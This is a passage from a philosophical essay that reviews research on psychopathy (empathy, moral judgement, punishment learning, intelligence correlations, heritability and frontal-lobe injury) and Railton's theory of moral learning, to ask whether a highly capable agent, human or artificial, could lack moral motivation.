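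This instruction does not always work. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. The prisoners looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. High scorers responded fairly normally when they imagined their own pain, but abnormally when they imagined another person's. The amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion and pain, were less active in prisoners with higher scores on the interpersonal-affective factor. The two experiments used different materials and different instructions ("feel with him" and "imagine that this is happening to him"). With so few psychopaths in either study, we can't tell whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

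Brain activity is also an imperfect guide to empathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, by Chang and colleagues, describes experiments in which psychopathic participants judged other people's feelings as accurately as anyone else, although their brains responded differently. Conversely, a man whose brain's pain regions respond normally to someone's injury may feel sorry for the victim, or may only know more precisely how much it hurts.

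The argument about amoral agents depends heavily on whether psychopaths cannot take other people's perspective or can but usually do not. If they cannot, their indifference might be a kind of ignorance, and a critic could say that a more capable agent would understand other people better and so would care about them. That reply is much weaker if psychopaths can already understand others when it is useful to them. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, interprets Drayton's result to mean that psychopaths take another person's perspective when it helps them reach a goal and ignore it when it does not. The accountant might vividly imagine a pensioner's anxiety while writing a letter to reassure him, but not think of it at all while moving his money.

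But if psychopaths can empathise on request, it is harder to call them wholly indifferent. Most experiments record how people react when they only watch, and *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that a weak reaction in these conditions does not show that psychopaths are unable to react more strongly. They may pay less attention to other people's emotions, or be less motivated to respond. If a simple instruction can produce a nearly normal response, they have at least part of what makes other people's suffering matter to the rest of us.

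### Moral judgement that is impaired but not absent

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks psychopaths lack something more basic than attention. He and his collaborators tested prisoners for implicit moral attitudes, the automatic reactions that normally accompany moral beliefs. Participants saw a word such as "murder" just before something they had to respond to. Words for moral wrongs automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners with low psychopathy scores. This effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners with high scores, although other unpleasant words affected them normally. The reactions take less than a second, so they are very hard to fake.

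Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and that they use moral words as if in inverted commas. This is compatible with the sorting study, which he co-wrote, because someone can know which acts are wrong without feeling any aversion to them. But his conclusion seems stronger than the experiment supports. A person might feel nothing in the first second after reading "murder" and still have some reluctance to kill when he thinks about it, just as an experienced surgeon may lose any automatic aversion to blood and still care about her patients.

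Victor Kumar takes an intermediate position in *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016). He objects that internalists and externalists each start by assuming their own definition of moral judgement. He suggests treating moral judgement as a natural kind, a category whose members share a cluster of features that scientists can investigate. When ordinary people judge something to be morally wrong, they tend to think that it is serious, that it would also be wrong elsewhere, and that its wrongness does not depend on anyone's authority. Kumar argues that psychopaths' judgements only partly have these features, so their capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent.

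If Kumar is right, psychopaths do not refute internalism, because their weak motivation accompanies weak moral judgement. He still thinks they are a problem for internalism, because it cannot explain their deficits. On his view, the first step of the argument is true of psychopaths only to a degree, since they partly understand morality and are partly unmoved by it. The size of the impairment is uncertain, because the evidence for it includes Blair's experiments, and the forced-choice version of the task gave a different result.

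Games played for real money test what people do rather than what they say. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* reports four such games with prisoners in Greece, who also completed a questionnaire on psychopathic traits. Prisoners with higher scores cooperated less and were less likely to return a favour. In the trust game, the second player moves after his partner, so if he acts selfishly, fear of being cheated can't be the reason. The exception was a bribery game, in which psychopathy scores did not predict who offered bribes. The differences were again of degree, and the scores came from the prisoners' own answers.

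### Doubts about the missing conscience

Some researchers deny that high scorers lack a conscience. In *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?*, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed three claims that experts use to justify the checklist's role in legal decisions, including the claim that it identifies people without a conscience. They found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that high scorers have deficits in moral judgement.

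Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* discusses a 2025 systematic review by Larsen and three colleagues of research on empathy and emotion recognition in people assessed with the checklist. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that the legal system has misused the diagnosis. Cooperman's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (2026) quotes an essay in which Larsen states that diagnosed psychopaths perform exactly like other people in empathy experiments. He adds that measures such as heart rate and skin conductance do not support the belief that their emotions are shallow.

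Larsen's scepticism about the stereotype is reasonable, but his strongest claims go beyond the evidence. Small, inconsistent experiments can fail to find a deficit even if one exists. The 2020 review also considered only the traditional kind of dilemma, in which a willingness to sacrifice someone may reflect either concern for the greater number or disregard for the rule against killing. Researchers using a newer method that separates these two motives have found that people with more psychopathic traits give less weight to moral norms. The results of Drayton, Meffert and Sinnott-Armstrong, though each is open to question, are also hard to reconcile with the claim that psychopaths respond to others exactly as everyone else does.

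Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that it predicts behaviour. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, ranks psychopathy among the strongest predictors of dangerousness in the study of mental disorder. This is good evidence that the scores are meaningful, but it does little to show that high scorers lack a conscience. Past offences raise a person's score, and someone with a violent past is more likely to be violent again whether or not he feels remorse.

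Larsen's work does not support the bleak conclusion Cooperman draws from it, that if psychopathy does not exist, the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still do not care. Such people would be perfect examples for the argument, but if Larsen is right, people who score high on the checklist respond to suffering much as others do and commit crimes for other reasons. He describes the murderer Ted Bundy, whom many regard as the typical psychopath, as a man with delusions, violent sexual urges and a history of substance misuse. The argument would then lose its most familiar examples, and its defenders would need a way other than the checklist to find indifferent people.

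### Competence outside prison

Studies of prisoners mostly miss psychopaths who commit crimes without being convicted. To study this group, Sharon Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) recruited men through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and asked them in confidence about crimes they had committed. *Autonomic Stress Reactivity and Executive Functions in Successful and Unsuccessful Criminal Psychopaths From the Community* compared 13 "successful" psychopaths, who admitted crimes but had no convictions, with 16 convicted psychopaths and 26 controls. The researchers measured the men's heart rates as they gave a speech about their own faults. The men also took a card-sorting test in which they had to notice and adjust to unannounced rule changes.

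The unconvicted psychopaths did better on the card-sorting test than both other groups. This is evidence against the idea that everyone with psychopathic traits adapts badly, which Maibom's description of psychopaths might suggest. But the sample was tiny, and "successful" meant only that a man had avoided conviction, which might have been due to luck or to committing less serious crimes. Temporary office work is also not a clear sign of outstanding ability.

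The heart-rate results complicate the argument, because the convicted psychopaths reacted less to the speech than the controls did, but the unconvicted ones reacted more. The unconvicted men, who were the more capable group, were therefore not emotionally flat, and their bodily reactions may have helped them sense danger and avoid arrest. They could still have been indifferent to their victims, since nervousness about one's own faults is not concern for other people, but the experiment did not test this.

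In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and executives whose companies had chosen them for development programmes. Eight of them, or 3.9 per cent, scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. These eight come closest to the competent but morally indifferent people that the argument requires. Someone with the maximum on every other item would still need six points from the interpersonal-affective items to reach 30, so all eight showed some of the core traits and still held responsible positions.

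Managers with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings from their companies for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, but worse ones for teamwork, management skill and overall performance. They seem to have been better at impressing their employers than at doing their jobs. Charm might explain the good ratings, but we should be careful about how much skill we attribute to psychopaths. Sinnott-Armstrong describes them as famously articulate, but when a reader questioned this, he replied that he had never seen evidence that they are especially articulate.

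We cannot infer from the figure of 3.9 per cent how common psychopathy is among managers. The companies had selected the participants, and Babiak, who worked for them as a consultant, scored the checklist from his own records and observations. Eight people are also too few for a reliable estimate. But an existence proof depends less on the prevalence estimate than on whether he scored those eight correctly.

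*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 92 samples on psychopathy and leadership. People with more psychopathic traits were very slightly more likely to become leaders and very slightly less effective as leaders. They were more clearly worse at inspiring followers and helping them develop, which is called transformational leadership. Most of this research used questionnaires about ordinary employees rather than clinical assessments of psychopaths, and other people's ratings of a leader partly reflect how much they like him. But if callousness severely damaged competence at work, we would expect these studies to find a much larger effect. The results suggest that people with somewhat elevated psychopathic traits perform about as well as their colleagues.

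These averages may hide traits with opposite effects. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (2012), Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues asked experts on American presidents to rate their personalities, and compared the results with historians' judgements of their performance. Presidents with more boldness, meaning social confidence and a lack of fear, got better ratings for leadership and handling of crises. Impulsive and antisocial traits showed no such association. Psychologists dispute whether boldness is part of psychopathy. A bold person may have a good conscience, so if boldness explains why some "psychopaths" succeed, their success doesn't show that competence can exist without moral motivation.

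The best description of an amoral but disciplined person comes from weaker evidence. In *The Search for the Successful Psychopath* (2010), Stephanie Mullins-Sweatt and colleagues asked psychologists and lawyers to describe someone they knew who was both psychopathic and successful. The people described were as callous and dishonest as psychopaths are usually thought to be, but far more conscientious: organised, persistent and self-disciplined. The accountant would fit this description well. But the respondents relied on memory, and nobody assessed the people they described. Respondents may also have chosen colleagues they disliked, or exaggerated the traits that made someone a good example.

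### Whether both halves occur in one person

The case for a limited version of the premise is fairly strong. This version holds that some people have markedly less concern for others than usual, can tell moral wrongs from other kinds, and still hold down jobs and manage their affairs about as well as their colleagues. No single study establishes this, but prisoners with high psychopathy scores can usually identify moral wrongs, managers with high scores in Babiak's study kept responsible jobs, and Landay's analysis found little loss of effectiveness in people with elevated traits. Unless the people in these studies are very different from one another, some people probably combine reduced concern, adequate moral knowledge and ordinary competence.

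The stronger version requires someone with no moral motivation at all and an outstanding ability to plan. Researchers have not documented such a person well, and their instruments are poorly suited to finding one. A person can get the maximum score for lack of remorse and still have felt some. Brain scans and reaction times have a similar limitation, because a group's average response can be weak even if every member has some moral feeling.

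Defenders of the argument may reply that an outstanding amoral planner would avoid prison, charm his colleagues and see no reason to volunteer for research. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that no such people exist. But it is not evidence that they do exist, and the same reply could be used to defend belief in almost any kind of person clever enough to hide.

The argument could use only the limited version and conclude, more modestly, that an agent can be competent with much less moral motivation than most people have. That would refute the view that competence requires a normal conscience, but not the view that it requires at least a little concern for others, perhaps because such concern helps people keep allies or learn from criticism. To answer the second view, we need to know whether people become less capable as their moral concern decreases.

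## Whether general ability and moral motivation develop together

There is a serious argument that lacking moral concern would make an agent less capable. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that moral sensitivity and general intelligence may come from the same learning process, so that removing one would damage the other. He does not claim that a clever amoral agent is impossible. His hypothesis supports weak convergence, the claim that greater general ability makes moral motivation more likely without guaranteeing it.

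### One way of learning about things and people

Railton suspects that general intelligence and the capacity for ethics are much more closely connected than in the picture he wants to replace, where engineers first build a complete general intelligence and then add a capacity for ethics. If they could add it this way, they could also remove it, and the machine would reason as well as before. He uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. Detecting these features requires moral understanding, while responding to them is closer to moral motivation.

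Railton's argument starts with infants. A baby depends on adults for nearly everything, so she needs to predict what they will do. By nine months infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour, and soon afterwards they can connect those goals with the means of reaching them. An infant may begin by assuming that other people want and know what she does, but this leads to bad predictions, and she gradually learns to represent their minds separately from her own. Railton compares this to the way foraging animals learn the layout of a place regardless of where they are in it. *Moral Learning* (Railton 2017) uses the example of rats that have explored a maze. While the rats rest, their brains construct short cuts they have never taken. A child with a similar map of her social world can recognise that something is bad for someone else, even if it doesn't affect her.

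Learning also requires trust. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked would never get it, because she would need her eyes to find it. Similarly, if she trusted nobody until they had proved trustworthy, she would miss the experiences that teach her whom to trust. Railton concludes that a good learner must start out willing to cooperate and become more selective later. He thinks this willingness extends to helping. In their second year, children try to help strangers who have failed at a task, without encouragement or reward, and by three or four they resist instructions from adults that seem harmful or unfair. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he says that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes and of other minds.

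Railton finds the same overlap in adults. Brain-imaging studies suggest that moral judgement relies heavily on a network that people also use to remember events, imagine possible futures and infer what others think. He also informally polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five workers only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and die. In another, you wave the five off the track, but a sixth person sees you, steps in the same direction and is killed. Most students reject beckoning and accept waving. They also say they would trust a room-mate less for having beckoned, but not for having waved. Railton infers that they judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, which draws on their general knowledge of people.

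All this is good evidence that moral understanding comes from general learning, but weaker evidence about motivation. Railton says an artificial system could do without human feelings if it modelled other people's internal states and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals when choosing what to do. These are separate requirements, and the need for accurate predictions explains only why a learner would meet the first. The accountant needs an excellent model of her pensioners' hopes and fears to keep them from asking questions, but she can treat those hopes and fears purely as facts to plan around.

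The infant's early willingness to cooperate is meant to fill this gap, and in humans it may do so. But an agent can cooperate with strangers at first, and continue only if they cooperate too, because this serves its goals better than suspicion would. Such an agent would learn from others as Railton describes without caring about them for their own sake.

### Exploiting a community and building one

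Manipulative people often do well, which is an obvious objection to the idea that general ability and moral motivation develop together. Railton accepts that people with Machiavellian personalities, who are cynical and calculating in their dealings with others, can be intelligent by ordinary measures and successful for a long time. But he points out that they succeed by exploiting ordinary people and practices. Building and sustaining a community that shares knowledge takes a different ability from exploiting one, and he thinks that ability is closer to what AI researchers ultimately want.

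He supports this with research on trust games, in which one player can hand money to another and hope for a fair return. Machiavellian players are more likely to adopt the self-interested strategy that economists call rational. Railton says this self-interested disposition does not predominate in any known human community, and that the communities that have most enlarged their abilities by working together are the furthest from it. His best example of what cooperation makes possible is language, since people listen to strangers only because enough speakers are sincere and try to be helpful. He also reports that two-year-old humans and chimpanzees are about equally good at solving problems alone, but only the children readily join others in a shared task and divide the rewards.

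The accountant also depends on a community of this kind. Her fraud works because pensioners trust financial statements, and they trust them because most accountants are honest. If every accountant falsified the books, nobody would have reliable figures, and she could not tell how much there was to steal.

Railton's distinction is important, but it concerns what a community can do rather than what an individual agent can do. A society composed only of people like the accountant might never develop science, yet one of them could still become a first-rate scientist in a society that already had it. Machines may be in a similar position, because a system that learns from centuries of published human work benefits from that cooperation without having taken part in it.

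Agents can also cooperate without moral motivation. Railton imagines a fleet of self-driving cars that learn faster by sharing their driving data instead of each keeping its own for strategic advantage. They surely would learn faster, but they only need a rule that makes them share. He also observes that governments and companies can keep commitments without feelings. They may do so for as long as it is in their interest, and an agent that cooperates on those terms might stop once it no longer needs its partners. So intelligent agents have a reason to cooperate, but this does not show that they must care about one another to do it well.

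### Learning from punishment

Railton also appeals to psychopathy. He says research has found that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and representing likely bad outcomes for themselves and others. This contradicts the popular idea that they are supremely rational and controlled. He cites reviews by James Blair, whose laboratory also produced one of the clearest experiments on the subject.

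*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) describes a game played by 19 psychopathic and 21 comparison participants. One of eight numbers appeared on each trial, and the player could respond to it or leave it alone. Responding to four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and responding to the other four lost the same amounts. Each number came up ten times over 80 trials, and players had to learn from the results which numbers to avoid. Someone who responded every time would finish with nothing, while someone who already knew the winning numbers would win 41,010 points.

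Psychopaths responded to losing numbers more often than the comparison group. These mistakes are called passive avoidance errors, because the player fails to hold back from something that has brought punishment. The size of the reward affected both groups, so the psychopaths could learn from gains. But only the comparison group adjusted to the size of the loss, while psychopaths were no more careful when a number lost them 2,000 points than when it lost them 1.

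This supports the view that psychopaths lack some practical ability as well as moral concern. Nobody suffers when a player loses points, so indifference to others cannot directly explain the errors. The results do not rule out that the psychopaths were playing for the pleasure of winning and not for a high total. In that case, a defender of orthogonality could say that they cared less about losing, and that the experiment therefore measured their goals, not their intelligence. But if they wanted a high total, they should have cared equally about losing 2,000 points and gaining 2,000, because one cancels the other.

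It is also uncertain whether the problem is specific to psychopathy. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, used Blair's game with 17 violent offenders who were psychopaths, 28 violent offenders who were not, and 21 men without criminal records. All the offenders had antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on a long history of antisocial behaviour. The researchers expected the psychopaths to make the most avoidance errors, but the overall difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups of offenders did not differ significantly on this or any other test. Both had poorer working memory than the non-offenders and made worse decisions when gambling, although all three groups had similar IQs.

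With only 17 psychopaths, De Brito and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if the two groups of offenders are alike, poor learning from punishment is associated with a violent and disorderly life, whether or not the person is callous. Such poor learning would then be weak evidence that moral concern and practical ability depend on each other.

Students with psychopathic traits seem to learn well enough. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested 98 students in two experiments on a task with rewards and punishments, and found no differences in performance between those with stronger and weaker traits. They then fitted a standard model of learning to the students' choices:

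new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate determines how much that surprise changes a person's expectation. Suppose she expects to lose 10 points and loses none. With a learning rate of 0.5 she will expect to lose 5 next time, and with a rate of 0.2 she will still expect to lose 8. Students with stronger psychopathic traits had a lower learning rate for this kind of surprise, when an outcome that could have been a loss turned out better than expected. This difference did not make them worse at the task.

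### Missing what lies outside the current goal

Other experiments suggest that psychopaths can learn from punishment if they are paying attention to it. Joseph Newman and David Kosson reported one of the earliest in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986). They had 60 prisoners play a computer game that involved learning when to respond and when to hold back. Psychopaths failed to hold back more often than other prisoners in a version where they could win money as well as lose it, but did just as well in a version where they could only lose it.

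Rothemund et al. (2012) contrast two explanations of psychopaths' weak emotional responses. On Blair's account, the basic emotional reaction to important events is deficient, partly because of unusual activity in the amygdala, but psychopaths should still be able to work out intellectually which events lead to which outcomes. On Newman's response modulation model, these weak responses may result from a problem in controlling attention. A psychopath pursuing a goal tends to miss information that is not part of it, including signs that he should stop.

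Newman's account explains why the prisoners did well when avoiding losses was their only goal. It also fits the dot-counting experiment by Drayton, Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers, in which high scorers tended to overlook the figure's perspective unless the task required them to consider it. Baskin-Sommers, a psychologist, has worked with Newman on attention in psychopathy.

If Newman is right, the same narrow attention could make someone both reckless and callous. A man intent on robbing a shop might miss the camera above the door for the same reason that he hardly notices the shopkeeper's fear. This would explain why the two failings often occur together without supposing that either causes the other. An agent could also have only one of them. A careful planner could check for everything that might interfere with her own goal, including cameras, and still give no weight to the shopkeeper's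 fear.

### Psychopathy and intelligence tests

If moral concern and general ability developed together, we might expect psychopathic people to do worse on intelligence tests. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested this idea against the opposite one, that intelligent people are more likely to be manipulative because they can get away with it. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the dark triad traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism) ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically significant. They concluded that people with these traits are on average neither exceptionally intelligent nor unintelligent people who manipulate others to make up for a lack of ability.

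However, they excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, who include many of the people with the most severe psychopathy. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included both groups. Across 105 correlations, total psychopathy scores correlated with intelligence at −0.07, so differences in one account for about half of one per cent of the variation in the other. The interpersonal-affective factor had no relation to intelligence (0.01), while the antisocial factor had a weak negative one (−0.09). The negative correlation for total scores therefore seems to come mostly from impulsive and antisocial behaviour, not from callousness and manipulation.

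But the first factor may show no overall relation with intelligence because its two parts have opposite relations with it. When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues separated them, interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, were correlated with slightly higher intelligence (r = 0.14), and affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, with slightly lower intelligence (r = −0.16). The affective traits are the closest thing in these data to a lack of moral motivation, so their correlation with lower intelligence is the best support for Railton in the research on IQ. This support is weak, because each estimate comes from only about six to twelve results and the affective traits account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in intelligence.

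The results also varied a good deal between studies. Higher psychopathy was associated with lower intelligence in samples of women (−0.19), but not reliably in samples of men (−0.03). Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues attributed about 83 per cent of the variation between studies of total psychopathy to real differences rather than chance, so the average may not describe any particular group well.

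*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three dark traits, apart from a small negative correlation with the antisocial factor of psychopathy. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes online research and tools on reasoning, found a larger negative correlation (−0.24) between IQ and sadism in a sample of 701 people, but only −0.02 for Machiavellianism. A sadist cares very much whether other people suffer, so an agent that is indifferent to others and calmly uses them for its own ends has more in common with a Machiavellian.

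These results seriously weaken the claim that psychopaths are less intelligent in the ordinary sense. They weaken Railton's hypothesis less, because he uses "intelligence" to mean a capacity for open-ended problem-solving, much of it with other people. An IQ test taker works alone for an hour or so on problems someone else chose, with everything relevant printed on the page. On Newman's account, psychopaths should do well in these conditions, because the test never requires them to notice anything outside the task. They could therefore have normal IQs and still manage their lives badly.

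### What a weak correlation means for very intelligent people

Weak correlations can make a noticeable difference at the extremes. Suppose psychopathic traits and intelligence follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two variables), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we call the most psychopathic 2 per cent of people psychopaths, the threshold is a score of about 2.05. If the correlation between the traits is *r*, people whose intelligence is 2 standard deviations above average (an IQ of about 130) have psychopathy scores with an average of 2*r* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

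With a correlation of −0.10, people with an IQ of 130 have an average psychopathy score of −0.20. The threshold is then about 2.25 above their average, and 1.2 per cent of them exceed it, instead of 2 per cent. With a correlation of −0.30, their average is −0.60 and only about 0.3 per cent exceed the threshold. That is still about 2,700 psychopaths per million people with an IQ of 130, so clever psychopaths would not be very hard to find with either correlation.

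The table applies the same calculation to the correlations Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found, treating each part of psychopathy as a separate trait with its own threshold at the top 2 per cent.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Share above the threshold at an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | −0.07 | 1.4% |
| Interpersonal-affective factor | 0.01 | 2.1% |
| Antisocial factor | −0.09 | 1.2% |
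| Interpersonal traits only | 0.14 | 3.7% |
| Affective traits only | −0.16 | 0.8% |

These figures are only illustrations. Real psychopathy scores do not follow a bell curve closely, especially in the general population, where most people score near the bottom.

The formula probably does not apply to machines far more intelligent than the people who supplied the data, so even if psychopathy is rarer among people with an IQ of 130, we cannot infer that it would be almost unknown in such machines. At 6 standard deviations above average intelligence, the correlation of −0.16 would put only about 0.1 per cent of agents above the threshold for affective traits, but the correlation of 0.14 would put 11 per cent above the threshold for interpersonal traits. Very intelligent agents would then hardly ever be callous but would quite often be manipulative, although in humans these traits tend to go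 together.

Even in humans, the relation may not be linear. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that people with very high or very low levels of the dark traits may be less intelligent than people in between. And a correlation describes how two traits vary among people with similar brains, most of whom grew up among people who taught them to consider others, so we can't infer from it what would happen if engineers changed one trait and left the other alone.

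For the same reason, a correlation near zero would not show that moral motivation is easy to separate from intelligence in a machine. Almost everyone in these studies may have had enough moral concern to learn from others and cooperate with them. If intelligence is reduced only when moral concern falls below some minimum, comparing people above that minimum would not reveal the effect.

### Common causes and dependence

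Railton's hypothesis could mean that general ability depends on moral motivation, so that an agent without moral motivation would be less capable. It could also mean only that the two have a common cause, such as a single learning process, so that damage to this process harms both. Most of the evidence from psychopathy fits the second reading at least as well as the first.

A child who learns little from punishment may keep hitting other children even though they cry or refuse to play with her. As an adult, she may also fail to learn from losing jobs or going to prison. A single fault in learning would then have left her without moral concern or prudence. It would not follow that her lack of concern made her imprudent, or that a child without that fault would come to care about others.

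The difference matters for machines because engineers might avoid the common cause. If psychopaths plan badly because they learn badly from punishment, a system that learnt equally well from gains and losses could plan well whether or not it cared about anyone. If good planning required moral concern, designers would have to supply that concern or accept worse planning. Railton gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously for agents that depend on other people's trust, but he does not establish it for agents in general.

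The PCL-R may also exaggerate the connection, because it counts impulsivity and poor planning towards the diagnosis. Analysing the two factors separately reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Callous people are more likely than average to be impulsive, so a correlation with callousness may partly reflect impulsivity.

### How prison samples distort the comparison

Recruiting subjects from prisons introduces another bias, whose direction depends on the comparison group. Comparing imprisoned psychopaths with ordinary people outside prison will probably exaggerate the psychopaths' deficits, because more careful psychopaths are less likely to have been caught.

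Comparisons between prisoners can have the opposite problem. In a hypothetical town, callousness and intelligence are unrelated. Callous people there often go to prison whatever their intelligence, but other people go only if they are below average in intelligence. Every prisoner who is not callous is therefore below average, while about half the callous prisoners are above it. A researcher who studied only the prisoners would wrongly conclude that callous people in the town are more intelligent. Real courts are less selective, but the same effect could hide lower intelligence among callous people.

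Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found no significant difference between clinical, institutional and community samples in the overall correlation between psychopathy and intelligence. The samples did differ in the correlation between the antisocial factor and non-verbal intelligence, such as the ability to solve visual puzzles. This correlation was −0.24 in clinical samples, −0.13 in prisons and similar institutions, and 0.03 in the community. People with antisocial traits who stay out of institutions therefore seem to have no disadvantage in this kind of intelligence. This could mean that antisocial traits do little harm to intelligence, or that intelligence helps people with such traits stay out of trouble.

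### What one exception can refute

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a person has lost one ability but kept another. An excellent planner with no moral motivation would be a similar case, and would show that planning does not require moral motivation.

One such person would not refute weak convergence, just as one heavy smoker who lives to 100 does not show that smoking is harmless. Railton could accept the exception and still hold that people with less moral concern usually become less capable.

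The best test of Railton's hypothesis would be to change an agent's moral motivation and see whether its other abilities changed too. Researchers cannot run this experiment on people, though some brain injuries approximate it. With language models, they can at least try to train away prosocial behaviour and measure whether other abilities decline. A loss of general ability would support the hypothesis only if it resulted from the loss of moral motivation itself, not from other damage caused by the injury or training.

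## How psychopathy arises and why its origin matters for the comparison

An agent might lack moral motives because something damaged the mechanism that normally produces them, or because it never had such a mechanism. The difference matters because damage can also impair other abilities. If psychopathy is a disturbance in a brain built to be social, psychopaths' impulsiveness and poor learning may be side effects of that disturbance. We could then infer little from these traits about a machine that never had social motives.

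Three groups of people help to show whether this is so. Some are callous from early childhood, largely for genetic reasons. Others suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, as adults, and a very few suffer it as small children. Comparing these groups also helps to show whether people need moral motivation to learn what morality requires or only to act on what they have learnt.

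### Inherited callousness

Psychologists rarely call a child a psychopath. They refer instead to callous-unemotional traits, such as little guilt and little concern for other people's feelings, and treat them as a risk factor for later psychopathy. Viding and McCrory (2017) defend this caution in *Understanding the development of psychopathy* because the traits can change during childhood and nobody can be sure how a particular child will turn out.

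Researchers can estimate how far genes explain these traits by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), by Essi Viding and colleagues, used teachers' ratings of 3,687 twin pairs. From these, the researchers selected 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 standard deviations or more above average for callous-unemotional traits, roughly the top 10 per cent on a bell curve.

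The analysis measures how much closer to the average the callous children's twins score. Suppose the callous children score 2 standard deviations above average, their identical twins 1.5 and their fraternal twins 0.9. The identical twins then show 75 per cent of the callous children's difference from the average, and the fraternal twins 45 per cent. Fraternal twins share half as much of the relevant genetic variation, so researchers double the 30-point gap to get a heritability of 60 per cent. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the real figure as 67 per cent. Genes therefore seem to account for about two thirds of the difference between very callous seven-year-olds and average ones.

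Viding and colleagues also divided the most antisocial children into those who were very callous and those who were not. In the callous group, antisocial behaviour was 81 per cent heritable, with no detectable influence from the shared environment, meaning whatever besides genes makes children in the same family alike. In the other group, genes and the shared environment both had a moderate influence. Two children who hit their classmates equally often may therefore do so for different reasons.

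Later research suggests the traits are less permanent than a heritability of 67 per cent might imply. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at the ages of 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genes explained 76.5 per cent of the variation in children's starting levels but only 43.6 per cent in how those levels changed, and mostly different genes influenced the two. Scores at 7 and 16 correlated at only 0.31, so many children's positions relative to their peers changed considerably. Takahashi and colleagues also describe adoption studies in which children of antisocial biological parents had a higher risk of callousness even when adopted at or shortly after birth, though warm adoptive parents reduced that risk.

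These studies show that a child can become callous without a head injury or a cruel upbringing, but they don't show what the relevant genes do. The genes might make a child worse at learning from other people's distress or make that distress bother her less, and heritability would be the same either way.

Inherited callousness seems compatible with a fair amount of moral understanding. In the prison study by Aharoni and colleagues, men with high total psychopathy scores picked out moral wrongs about as well as other prisoners. If many of those men had been callous since childhood, they must have learnt to recognise moral wrongs without much concern for others to help them. But nobody followed them from childhood, and the men with the most callous and unemotional traits did somewhat worse.

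### Injury to an adult brain

One of the best-known neurological patients, E.V.R., was a successful professional with a happy marriage until surgeons removed a tumour from the underside of his frontal lobes. He still had superior scores on intelligence tests, but he went through two divorces and a series of business ventures that ended in bankruptcy. The neurologist Antonio Damasio coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for this kind of change.

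Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether E.V.R. had forgotten how social life works. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, predict their consequences, plan the steps towards a social goal and reason about a moral dilemma. He did at least as well as healthy people. He still knew what a sensible and decent person would do, but this knowledge no longer guided his conduct.

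Damasio proposes that the injury cut off emotional signals that normally make some options feel bad before a person chooses them. Some evidence comes from a gambling game in which players choose cards from two kinds of pack. One kind gives large immediate wins but larger losses later, while the other gives small wins and a profit in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the profitable packs, and their palms begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a risky one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the losing packs and do not sweat in this way beforehand.

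E.V.R. is a poor example of an amoral agent, because his own interests suffered at least as much as anyone else's. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others. The Iowa neurologists had studied more than 25 adult cases by 1999, and these patients generally did not steal or act violently. Such patients seem to have lost something that both prudence and morality need, rather than moral motives alone.

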